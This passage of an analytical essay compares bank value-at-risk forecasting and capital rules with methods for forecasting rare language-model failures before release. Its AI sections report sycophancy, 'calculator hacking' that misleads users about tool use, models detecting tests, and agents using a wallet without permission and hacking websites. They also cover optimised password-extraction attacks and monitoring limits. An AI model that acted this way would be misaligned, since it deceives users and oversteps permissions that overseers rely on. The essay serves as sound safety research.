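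Abboud and colleagues defend the American relief on the grounds that other models would have had about as many exceptions, so they attribute the exceptions to the market rather than to the banks' models. This is a fair reason not to penalise a bank, since a penalty meant to encourage better modelling achieves little if no better model is available. But it doesn't defend VaR as a warning, because if every model fitted to recent prices fails in the same weeks, the weakness is in the method, and a bank can't remove it by choosing a different version.

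The relief may also have weakened the penalty for model failures in later shocks. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models of European banks with Russian exposures failed, and risk managers again complained that the penalties were unjust (FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR*).

It is unclear how easily supervisors could repeat the relief under the 2019 rules. Abboud and colleagues think supervisors could adjust the multiplier in a crisis. But according to the BIS report, supervisors' general discretion in a crisis covers the tests on individual trading desks, not the bank-wide count that sets the multiplier.

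### Did capital cover the losses?

On the days with exceptions, the nine banks' opening positions lost $6.3 billion. Credit and interest rates accounted for nearly two thirds of this. Most of these banks still made money from trading overall, because income from new trades exceeded the losses. Trading volumes rose in March 2020, whereas in 2008 they had fallen sharply.

The banks therefore did not need their market-risk capital, but their losses can still be compared with it. If $3.3 billion was 9% of the requirement without relief, the requirement with relief was about $33 billion across all 32 banking groups subject to the rule. Losses of $6.3 billion would have used up about a fifth of that. The charge for ordinary VaR, the main part of the requirement that existed before 2009, was only $2.3 billion at the eight largest banks at the start of the year. The groups of banks don't match exactly,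 and the losses leave out all other days, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the newer charges made the cushion substantially larger.

The banks' profits in March 2020 are poor evidence of how they would have fared without public support. Credit had contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions, and on 23 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. Exceptions became rare about a week later. Without the purchases, the banks' positions might have kept losing money, and customers might have stopped trading, as they did in 2008.

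Authorities also relaxed the leverage ratio. The BIS report lists exemptions in seven jurisdictions, mostly for deposits at central banks, and gives some evidence that the ratio had been constraining dealers. In Britain, some of the cash loans that dealers make against government bonds count fully towards the ratio, while others largely cancel out. The extra interest on loans that counted fully rose from 0.01 percentage points before March to about 0.08 in mid-March.

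### Two losses that a 2008 stress year would miss

The euro-area debt crisis is a harder test of the choice of stress year than the pandemic. In 2008 investors treated most euro-area government bonds as a safe haven. From 2010 they began to doubt that Greece, and then several other governments, could repay. In March 2012 private holders of Greek bonds accepted a cut of more than half in face value.

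Suppose such a bond had a daily standard deviation of 0.3% in 2008. Its ten-day stressed VaR would be 2.2% of its value, and three times that is only 6.6%. The separate charge for defaults should help, but only if the bank recognises the danger. If the bank's model puts the chance of default within a year at 0.05%, a default falls beyond the 99.9% level and adds nothing to the charge for that bond alone.

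Exception counts would reveal little about this crisis, because banks held many of these bonds outside their trading books, and VaR does not apply there. Basel 2.5 was also barely in force. Losses on Italian and Spanish bonds might have been far larger if the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, had not promised in July 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

Archegos Capital Management, an American investment fund that had borrowed heavily, collapsed in late March 2021 in a fairly calm market. Banks had entered into contracts with Archegos called swaps, under which they paid it the gains on certain shares and collected the losses from it. They bought the same shares as a hedge. As long as Archegos could pay, gains and losses on the shares and swaps cancelled out, so replaying 2008 prices would have shown almost no risk. When it defaulted, the banks were left holding large blocks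 of a few companies' shares. If a bank held $5 billion of these shares, and their daily returns had a standard deviation of 5%, its one-day 99% VaR would have jumped from about zero to $580 million.

UBS had three exceptions in the first half of 2021, all apparently caused by Archegos (*UBS incurred two VAR breaches in Q2*), and a fourth near the end of the year (*UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4*). A fifth would have raised its multiplier. But an accurate model has about a one-in-four chance of producing four or more exceptions in a year, so the count alone would not have been cause for concern. No authority rescued Archegos or its lenders, so this case needs no allowance for public support, and it involved no change of regime. The models missed the risk because they assumed a hedge was certain to work, much as UBS's reports had done with its mortgage positions in 2007.

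### Tariffs and the shocks of 2026

Goldman Sachs lost $687 million on two days during sudden market swings in August 2024, in a quarter when its one-day VaR averaged $158 million (Global Trading's *Goldman lost $687m on two days during August turmoil*). On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs that set off weeks of volatility. American banks had their most exceptions since 2021, despite record trading revenue, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The article treats that combination as a sign of extremely skewed results. A simpler explanation is that trading revenue includes fees and new trades, while the losses that count as exceptions do not.

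There were also few exceptions. Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan had two each in the quarter, and Morgan Stanley had one. These five account for $570 million of the $631 million that large banks lost on days with exceptions. Six banks with accurate models would together average about four exceptions a quarter, so the tariff shock is weak evidence against the models. Trump's suspension of most of the new tariffs on 9 April may have limited the number of exceptions.

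The Federal Reserve still penalized JP Morgan, because these exceptions followed others in the preceding quarters. It raised the bank's multiplier to 3.5, the level for six exceptions in 250 days. An accurate model would have six or more exceptions in that period about 4% of the time.

Goldman Sachs had three more exceptions in the first quarter of 2026, which raised its multiplier above three for the first time in over a decade (Walker, 2026, *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*). It had six exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, so its multiplier would have risen above three then without the relief. Walker links the 2026 exceptions to the crisis in the Middle East and to energy and commodity markets.

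By August 2026, large American banks' VaR for shares was at its highest since 2020 (Buttle, 2026, *Equity VAR at top US banks hits highest level since 2020*). Exceptions at American banks still more than doubled in the third quarter, which Buttle (2026), in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*, associates with volatile interest rates. A high VaR in one market gives little protection against a shock in another. Supervisors let the penalties stand this time, and Bank of America and Goldman now face higher capital multipliers.

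### What the extra capital bought

March 2020 is strong evidence that VaR models still miss the start of a new market regime. The later episodes are weaker evidence because they were milder and produced only a few exceptions at each bank. None of them shows that the models can now predict a regime change.

The evidence that extra capital made these misses less harmful is weaker. The Basel Committee (2021) concluded that banks would have been under greater stress in 2020 without its reforms. This is plausible, but the Committee was judging its own work, and its argument rests mainly on banks' total capital and liquidity, of which market-risk capital is a small part. The Committee also acknowledged that most banks stayed well above their minimum requirements, so the pandemic did not clearly test whether they would use their buffers.

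If the $6.3 billion had all been lost in March, and losses had continued at the same pace with no trading income or public support to offset them, the old charge of $2.3 billion would have covered about eight trading days of losses. The $33 billion required in 2020 would have covered about five months.

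## What experiments on forecasting rare AI failures have tested

Developers of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also have to estimate how often rare failures occur from limited data. They test a model on thousands of queries before release, and users may then send it billions. If none of 1,000 test queries produces a dangerous answer, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A rate just below that would still mean almost three million failures in a billion queries.

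Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast failures that may be too rare to appear in testing. Their method extrapolates from the test queries that came closest to producing a failure, even if none of them did. Most of the team worked at the AI developer Anthropic.

### From near misses to a forecast

A language model normally picks its words at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same query can get different answers. The elicitation probability, p, is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to a given query shows a particular behaviour. One harmless answer is weak evidence that p is zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model always chose its most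 probable words, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer, but 74% got at least one when it answered each question 10,000 times at random.

The forecast has four steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. Estimate p for every query in the evaluation set.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score represents about 1 query in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100.
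4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The published formula has a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the step before it.

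Jones and colleagues justify the straight line with extreme value theory. They assume that the scores have the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution (ξ = 0 in the earlier formula for extreme losses). This tail is nearly exponential, so log S is nearly a straight line. Whether a given model's scores behave this way has to be tested empirically.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries has a p of one in a billion, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a p of one in a million. −log p therefore falls by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p falls by another third each time queries become ten times rarer.

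| Riskiest query in | −log p | p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.7 | 0.000000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |

The worst test query would fail once in a million attempts, but the worst of a million queries should fail about once in 60 attempts. Here a is −5.68 and b is −21.8. With the published sign, the forecast failure probability for the worst of a million queries would be 0.998.

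### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues used 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that does not refuse such requests wrote the queries. The researchers then measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes a single calculation instead of thousands of samples.

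The researchers divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. From each evaluation set, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set, which they call the worst-query risk. They did this for four models. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, a method they call log-normal because it treats −log p as log-normal. Like the normal formula for VaR, this method infers the tail from the average and the spread.

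| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
| Worst-query risk, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold, average error | 0.8 powers of ten | 3.7 powers of ten |
| Chance of at least one failure, average error | 1.3 powers of ten | 2.5 powers of ten |

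The line was clearly better than the log-normal fit, especially at avoiding underestimates of risk, which would give a developer false confidence. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the line's average error in worst-query risk by 0.7 powers of ten but barely changed the log-normal fit's error.

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast cannot tell whether it falls in the 72% or the 28%.

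Smaller tests measured something closer to real failures. Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from one model and checked whether they contained a key piece of the harmful information. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of the cases where p first exceeded one half during deployment, the forecast had predicted that it would.

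Another test used harmless instructions of the kind companies give a chatbot before users arrive, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. Jones and colleagues forecast the probability that the model would choose, for example, a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question under the riskiest of these instructions. The average error was only about 15%, though it was larger for questions on which no instruction in the evaluation set had raised that probability above one half.

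### A new kind of query

All these experiments drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same generator. For each substance in the main tests, a single prompt produced all 100,000 queries, which were split at random between the two sets. The experiments therefore tested whether a small sample from one regime can predict the extremes of a larger sample from the same regime. This is much like fitting a VaR model to some calm days and backtesting it on other calm days.

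Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shift, a change in the kinds of queries between evaluation and deployment. They hope that past queries represent future ones for many risks, but acknowledge that users apply a model in new settings and that adversaries adapt to it, which their simulated adversaries did not do.

In the invented example, if the fitted line is right, a million queries, each answered once, will produce about 0.13 failures on average, or roughly a one-in-eight chance of any failure. Suppose somebody then discovers a new kind of query with a p of 0.5, and it becomes 1 in 100,000 of all traffic. A million queries will now include about ten of these, which will produce about five failures, nearly forty times as many as before. A repeat of the original test would probably still give the same forecast, because the other 99.999% of the traffic has not changed.

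Testing could also miss a query that had been in the traffic all along. If the query made up 1 in 100,000 of the traffic, 1,000 test queries would miss it 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of including it at least once would take about 300,000. In the 1% of tests that did include it, the fit would be based on a frequency of 1 in 1,000, at least a hundred times the true one.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a general formula for this problem. Let a dangerous kind of query make up a share s of the test traffic and a share d of the deployment traffic. With m test queries and N deployment queries, the chance that it is absent from the test but present in deployment is

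(1 − s)^m × (1 − (1 − d)^N)

In the example, this is 99.0% if the query was always there (s = d = 0.00001) and 99.995% if it is new (s = 0). A thousand test queries therefore give almost no protection in either case. A developer who tested more of the same traffic could eventually find the old kind of query, but never the new kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures but differ by any amount in the far tail. So a developer can't show that the forecast still holds just by checking that this month's traffic looks like last month's.

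### Testing the forecast on rare and unfamiliar prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of the Jones forecast into parts. Some of it is noise, because the forecast uses only ten scores. Some arises because the true tail curves away from the straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Some arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks, which always lowers the forecast.

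They then tried the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They drew 44 prompts at random, forecast the highest probability in a larger random set, and repeated this 200 times for each setting. Across the eleven models tested, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

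Both sets of prompts came from the same collection, so the forecast failed without any distribution shift. The factors exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they describe the worst deployment size for each model and because 44 prompts is less than half of the smallest evaluation set that Jones and colleagues used. Forecasts can also be too high. For a closely related score on one model, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, but forecasts from 5,000 or 25,000 were too high. Forecasts of reply length were too high at all three sizes.

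Schwarzer and Niekum directly studied what happens when an evaluation set lacks a kind of query that appears in deployment. They built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% contained text that a computer had optimised to break this particular model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contained none of these optimised prompts about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contained some.

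They also tested a shift in the queries, taking the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The average squared error, measured in powers of ten, rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical miss grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000. The model was small and the shift artificial, but this is the clearest experimental evidence that a change in the queries can ruin a forecast of this type.

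Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its tail easier to forecast. Under the same shift, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 59. But the training used samples of the harsher prompts, so the developer would need to anticipate the shift. They did not test the method on an unanticipated shift.

### How little a query has to change

Users who ask for the same thing in different words can face quite different risks, even without a sophisticated attack. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, with no attempt to make them more effective. Some changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's elicitation probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. The second figure comes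 from the most extreme of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording has a much smaller effect.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk of unseen queries, with good results. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded questions in the evaluation set and the rest in the deployment set. Because each question had 25 versions, practically every question had some versions in both sets. The forecast was therefore based on other versions of nearly every question in the deployment set. A harder test would have kept all the versions of a question in the same set, so that the deployment set contained unfamiliar questions.

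### When researchers specify the inputs exactly

Another line of work defines the distribution of inputs with mathematical precision. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used eight such distributions, including random strings of English words and of computer code. In each, every token (a word or part of a word) is drawn at random, independently of the others. The "failure" was a small language model producing one particular token next. The model's output is fixed for each input, so the probability of failure measures how often the distribution produces an input that leads to that token.

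Wu and Hilton selected tokens whose true probability lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would usually not produce a selected token even once.

The best method was importance sampling, which deliberately searches for inputs that cause the failure and then corrects for testing them more often than they normally occur. If a dangerous phrase appears in one input in a million, a researcher can put it into half of the test inputs and count each resulting failure as two millionths of a failure. The alternative was to fit a distribution to values inside the model and extrapolate its tail, which is closer to what Jones and colleagues did. The simplest version used a normal curve and was barely better than guessing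 the same number every time.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that caused the failure and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Their best extrapolation method tended to overestimate the probabilities.

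Parulekar and Liu's new method was less biased, but the older one sometimes scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. The best estimator therefore depends on what it is used for, as the best window for VaR did.

Both papers give distribution shift as a reason for the research, because an adversary can make a rare input common, but neither changes the distribution in its experiments. Importance sampling could in principle reweight the old results for a new distribution, but this requires writing down that distribution, which a developer cannot do for next year's queries.

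Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible input some probability. An estimate above zero would then show that a failure is possible. It would not measure how often the failure will happen when the model is used, because it would depend on the probabilities the researcher chose for the inputs.

### Forecasts checked against real traffic

OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often a model would misbehave with how often it did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. An automated grader judged the replies in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in real conversations. The study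 covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption in 11 of all 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

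The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own users and from the previous model's users. The change in prompts alone would have made the forecast wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. This looks more like UBS's error of measuring one asset with data from another than like a change of regime.

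Williams and colleagues also repeated the exercise with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, a much older calibration window. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to 2.44 with the older ones. For these failures, old and somewhat unrepresentative data made forecasts less accurate but not useless.

This is the best evidence that forecasts can stay accurate when usage changes in ordinary ways, but it covers only failures common enough to count. A new attack that makes up 1 in 100,000 queries would hardly change the rate of a failure that already occurs once in 1,000 replies, but it could greatly affect the rate of one that had never occurred. The results also exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software.

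Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new set of tools. Their method also cannot count failures too rare for its sample. A simulation of one million conversations would miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million about 90% of the time. They propose simulating more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and correcting for the bias this introduces, but this would still miss a failure that no old conversation can trigger.

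## How far the comparison holds for AI systems in use

A forecast of rare AI failures would go wrong as VaR did if four things were true: the forecast depends on the queries used to make it, usage changes after release, the change makes dangerous queries more common, and the developer finds out late. The forecasting experiments mainly tested the first. Evidence on the other three has to come from systems in use, and it is patchier.

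### Dependence on past queries

Forecasts of rare failures depend strongly on the data they are fitted to, as Schwarzer and Niekum found when they fitted a forecast only to the mildest attacks. Forecasts of common failures depend on that data much less, and most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts had causes other than changes in users' prompts.

OpenAI's replay of past conversations is close to historical simulation. Both methods can reveal a new weakness under old conditions, but they can't show what happens under conditions missing from the record, so Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. Their check on GPT-5.4 covered only the second and third weeks after its release, so it can't show whether such a forecast stays accurate over longer periods.

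### Changes in usage

How people use a model changes even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Users did not cause all of this variation, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods. In the categories with the largest changes, switching to a new model mattered more.

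A slower change, in how people used ChatGPT, came to light in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm in such advice than in help with computer code.

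The change in usage did not cause this failure, though. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, much as UBS's risk reports had no entry for its super senior tranches. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The new model did well on the existing tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the test and trial results.

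Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are a larger change in what people use AI for. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. The model paid the fees for a test from a wallet it had no permission to use, though the tokens had little real value. No user was hostile, so the case is evidence that new abilities bring new failures, not that queries are becoming more dangerous.

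### Are dangerous queries more common?

The best figures on hostile use come from Japan, where companies must report personal data leaks within three to five days of discovering them. The table combines counts from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and the daily rates are calculated from those counts.

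| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | under 200 a month | under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate rose fivefold between September and the first half of October. That looks like a change of regime, but part of the increase may come from how attacks are counted, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. The count also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* says that many of the attacks are thought to involve AI, but gives no number.

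Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 but gave no count (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none exploited a novel weakness.

Both sources count attacks or victims, not queries to any one model. The NCSC found attackers using cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, and buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The developer of an open model never sees the attackers' queries. For a commercial developer, the share of dangerous queries also depends on how fast its harmless traffic grows. These figures therefore make the third premise plausible but don't measure it.

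In the invented example used earlier, a million queries produced 0.13 failures on average. If hostile queries account for all of those failures and become five times as common, the average rises to 0.65, and the chance of at least one failure rises from about one in eight to nearly one in two. That increase is serious, but a factor of five is well within the usual error of these forecasts. By comparison, the new kind of query in the same example raised failures nearly fortyfold. The NCSC's description fits the milder case, in which old attacks become more common.

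### How late developers find out

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Millions of conversations can take place in that time, but the response was still quick compared with 2007, when few banks recognised and reversed a mistake within a week.

The agents' failures took longer to surface. OpenAI issued its first reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). A month after the first reports, the company described two incidents it rated critical, which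 it had discovered and disclosed only months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

A company may know about an incident long before disclosing it, so a late disclosure does not prove a late discovery. But Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that outside researchers found attacks OpenAI had not disclosed, against Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. The fourth premise therefore seems to hold for some agents, but not for a change that millions of users notice at once.

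### Was there a forecast to refute?

None of these events clearly contradicts a numerical forecast, because nobody appears to have published one that covered them. OpenAI was not tracking sycophancy before the 2025 update. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate of software patches when Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC warned on 21 September 2026 that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. Two months later, Chismon and two colleagues dated the marked rise in attacks to September. His warning was right, but it included no numerical forecast.

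Williams and colleagues made a falsifiable prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate above about 1 in 35,000 replies. The threshold follows from their sample of roughly 700,000 replies and their assumption that an audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour occurring at the threshold rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

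The audit found nothing new, so the prediction held. But a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies would appear in such a sample only 0.7 times on average, so the result gives almost no information about behaviours that rare. The test also left out OpenAI's coding agent, so it could not have provided warning of the agent incidents. The comparison with 2007 therefore lacks its most important evidence, a published forecast of rare failures that proved wrong when real usage changed.

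### How developers now match tests to real use

OpenAI had long used real prompts in its tests, but mostly unusual ones. Its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, report results on "challenging prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave. Replaying ordinary conversations better predicts what will happen after release. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the actual rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and the challenging prompts did so 7 times.

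Extremist content, one of the rarest categories, shows the limits of both. Williams and colleagues give these figures for three releases:

| Model | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Replay forecast, per 100,000 replies | Actual rate, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The challenging prompts showed no sign of a problem, and the replay gave the same forecast each time while the actual rate varied almost sixfold. A forecast this low is based on a handful of replies. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI puts the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages and says it still needs adversarial testing for rarer failures.

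Replaying real conversations also helps keep a language model from recognising that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. Banks don't have this problem, because share prices are the same whether or not anyone is backtesting a risk model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

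Agent sessions are harder to replay, because they depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses, starting from 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When a model was then used to tell real sessions from simulated ones, the simulations initially passed as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only network services.

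Companies that build on other firms' models face the same obstacle. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system that tests customer-service agents by running 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The simulation found agents that failed to call their tools properly. But the system replaces any tool that could change a customer's records with a mock version, so the real effects of the agents' actions remain untested until release.

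For that reason, developers also test during release. In a shadow deployment, a new model answers live queries, but users never see its answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new model first, and the developer compares the results before releasing it more widely. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes both as standard responses to the limits of offline testing, along with rapid rollback to the earlier version. Both methods catch a problem only if the developer measures something affected by it. OpenAI's small trial in April 2025 measured whether users liked the update, a test on which a sycophantic model does well.

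### Where banks and AI developers differ

AI developers have some advantages over banks. A bank cannot stage a market crisis to see how its portfolio would do, but a developer can write hostile queries, or have a model write them, and test the answers before release. It can also put the same million queries to the old model and the new one, which isolates the effect of a change in a way no bank can. If it finds a fault, it can often correct the model or withdraw it, whereas UBS knew what it owned in August 2007 but could not sell it.

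These advantages have limits. Staging a crisis carries some risk. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Correcting a model produces a different model, whose failures must be estimated again. And a developer cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

Other differences make the developer's position worse. Hostile users search for queries that make the model fail, whereas a market crisis is not aimed at any particular bank. Suppose these users make 1,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of query, and only one kind ever succeeds, half the time. About five attempts will succeed. If the users learn which kind works and all switch to it, about 500 will succeed, although the model has not changed. Attackers also adapt to new defences, so failure rates on old attacks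 can understate the danger.

Banks have this problem too, to a lesser extent. A trading desk that buys whatever its risk model rates as safe is in effect searching for the model's mistakes, as happened at UBS. But the desk shares some of its bank's gains and losses, which gives it a reason to hold back that an attacker lacks.

A bank also learns of most trading losses the next day, because its positions have prices. A developer has no comparable daily record of harmful answers. If a developer checks a million replies and finds no failures, the true rate is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence, provided that its automated grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only one in ten, the bound rises to about 30 in a million. False alarms also make rare failures hard to find. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, a failure that occurs once in a million replies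 is hidden among about 1,000 false alarms. Williams and colleagues add that finding deception often relies on reading a model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing in future models.

The most important difference is that capital can absorb a bank's losses, but it can't undo the worst AI failures. A bank with enough capital survives a loss its model did not predict, so regulators can tolerate a poor forecast if the buffer is large enough. An AI developer can set money aside for ordinary claims, but no reserve undoes an attack that kills thousands of people. The developer therefore can't set a tolerable number of exceptions for such failures and count them. Even to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, it would need three billion queries without a failure, all representative of future usage.

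### A second forecast for hostile queries

Following the example of stressed VaR would mean keeping two forecasts, one fitted to ordinary traffic and one to hostile queries. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues have already published forecasts of the second kind, fitted to harmful queries. Neither team proposed using the hostile forecast as a condition for release, in the way stressed VaR sets a bank's capital. That idea is extrapolated from the bank rules.

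Two forecasts would let a developer work out how hostile its traffic could become before failures exceeded a chosen limit. If r₀ is the failure rate on ordinary queries, r₁ the rate on hostile ones and L the limit, the largest tolerable share of hostile queries is

h = (L − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose the model fails on 1 in 100 million ordinary queries and 1 in 10,000 hostile ones, and the limit on its overall failure rate is 1 in a million. The model reaches that limit when about 1% of queries are hostile. The developer only has to notice when the hostile share approaches 1%, not predict it in advance.

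This is probably the most useful of the financial remedies, and it should work better for AI developers than for banks, because developers can produce new hostile queries every month without waiting for a crisis. But it has the same weakness as a stress year. If someone finds a new kind of query that succeeds half the time, the tolerable share falls to 2 in a million, which is too small to monitor by sampling.

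### Faster updating

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast in real time. A developer would track the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic and estimate how much longer it could keep the model in service at low risk. This can give earlier warning than updating VaR, because elicitation probabilities can rise before any query has produced a failure, while a bank learns that volatility has risen only once prices move sharply. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, but their evidence for this is uncertain because the models' instructions changed.

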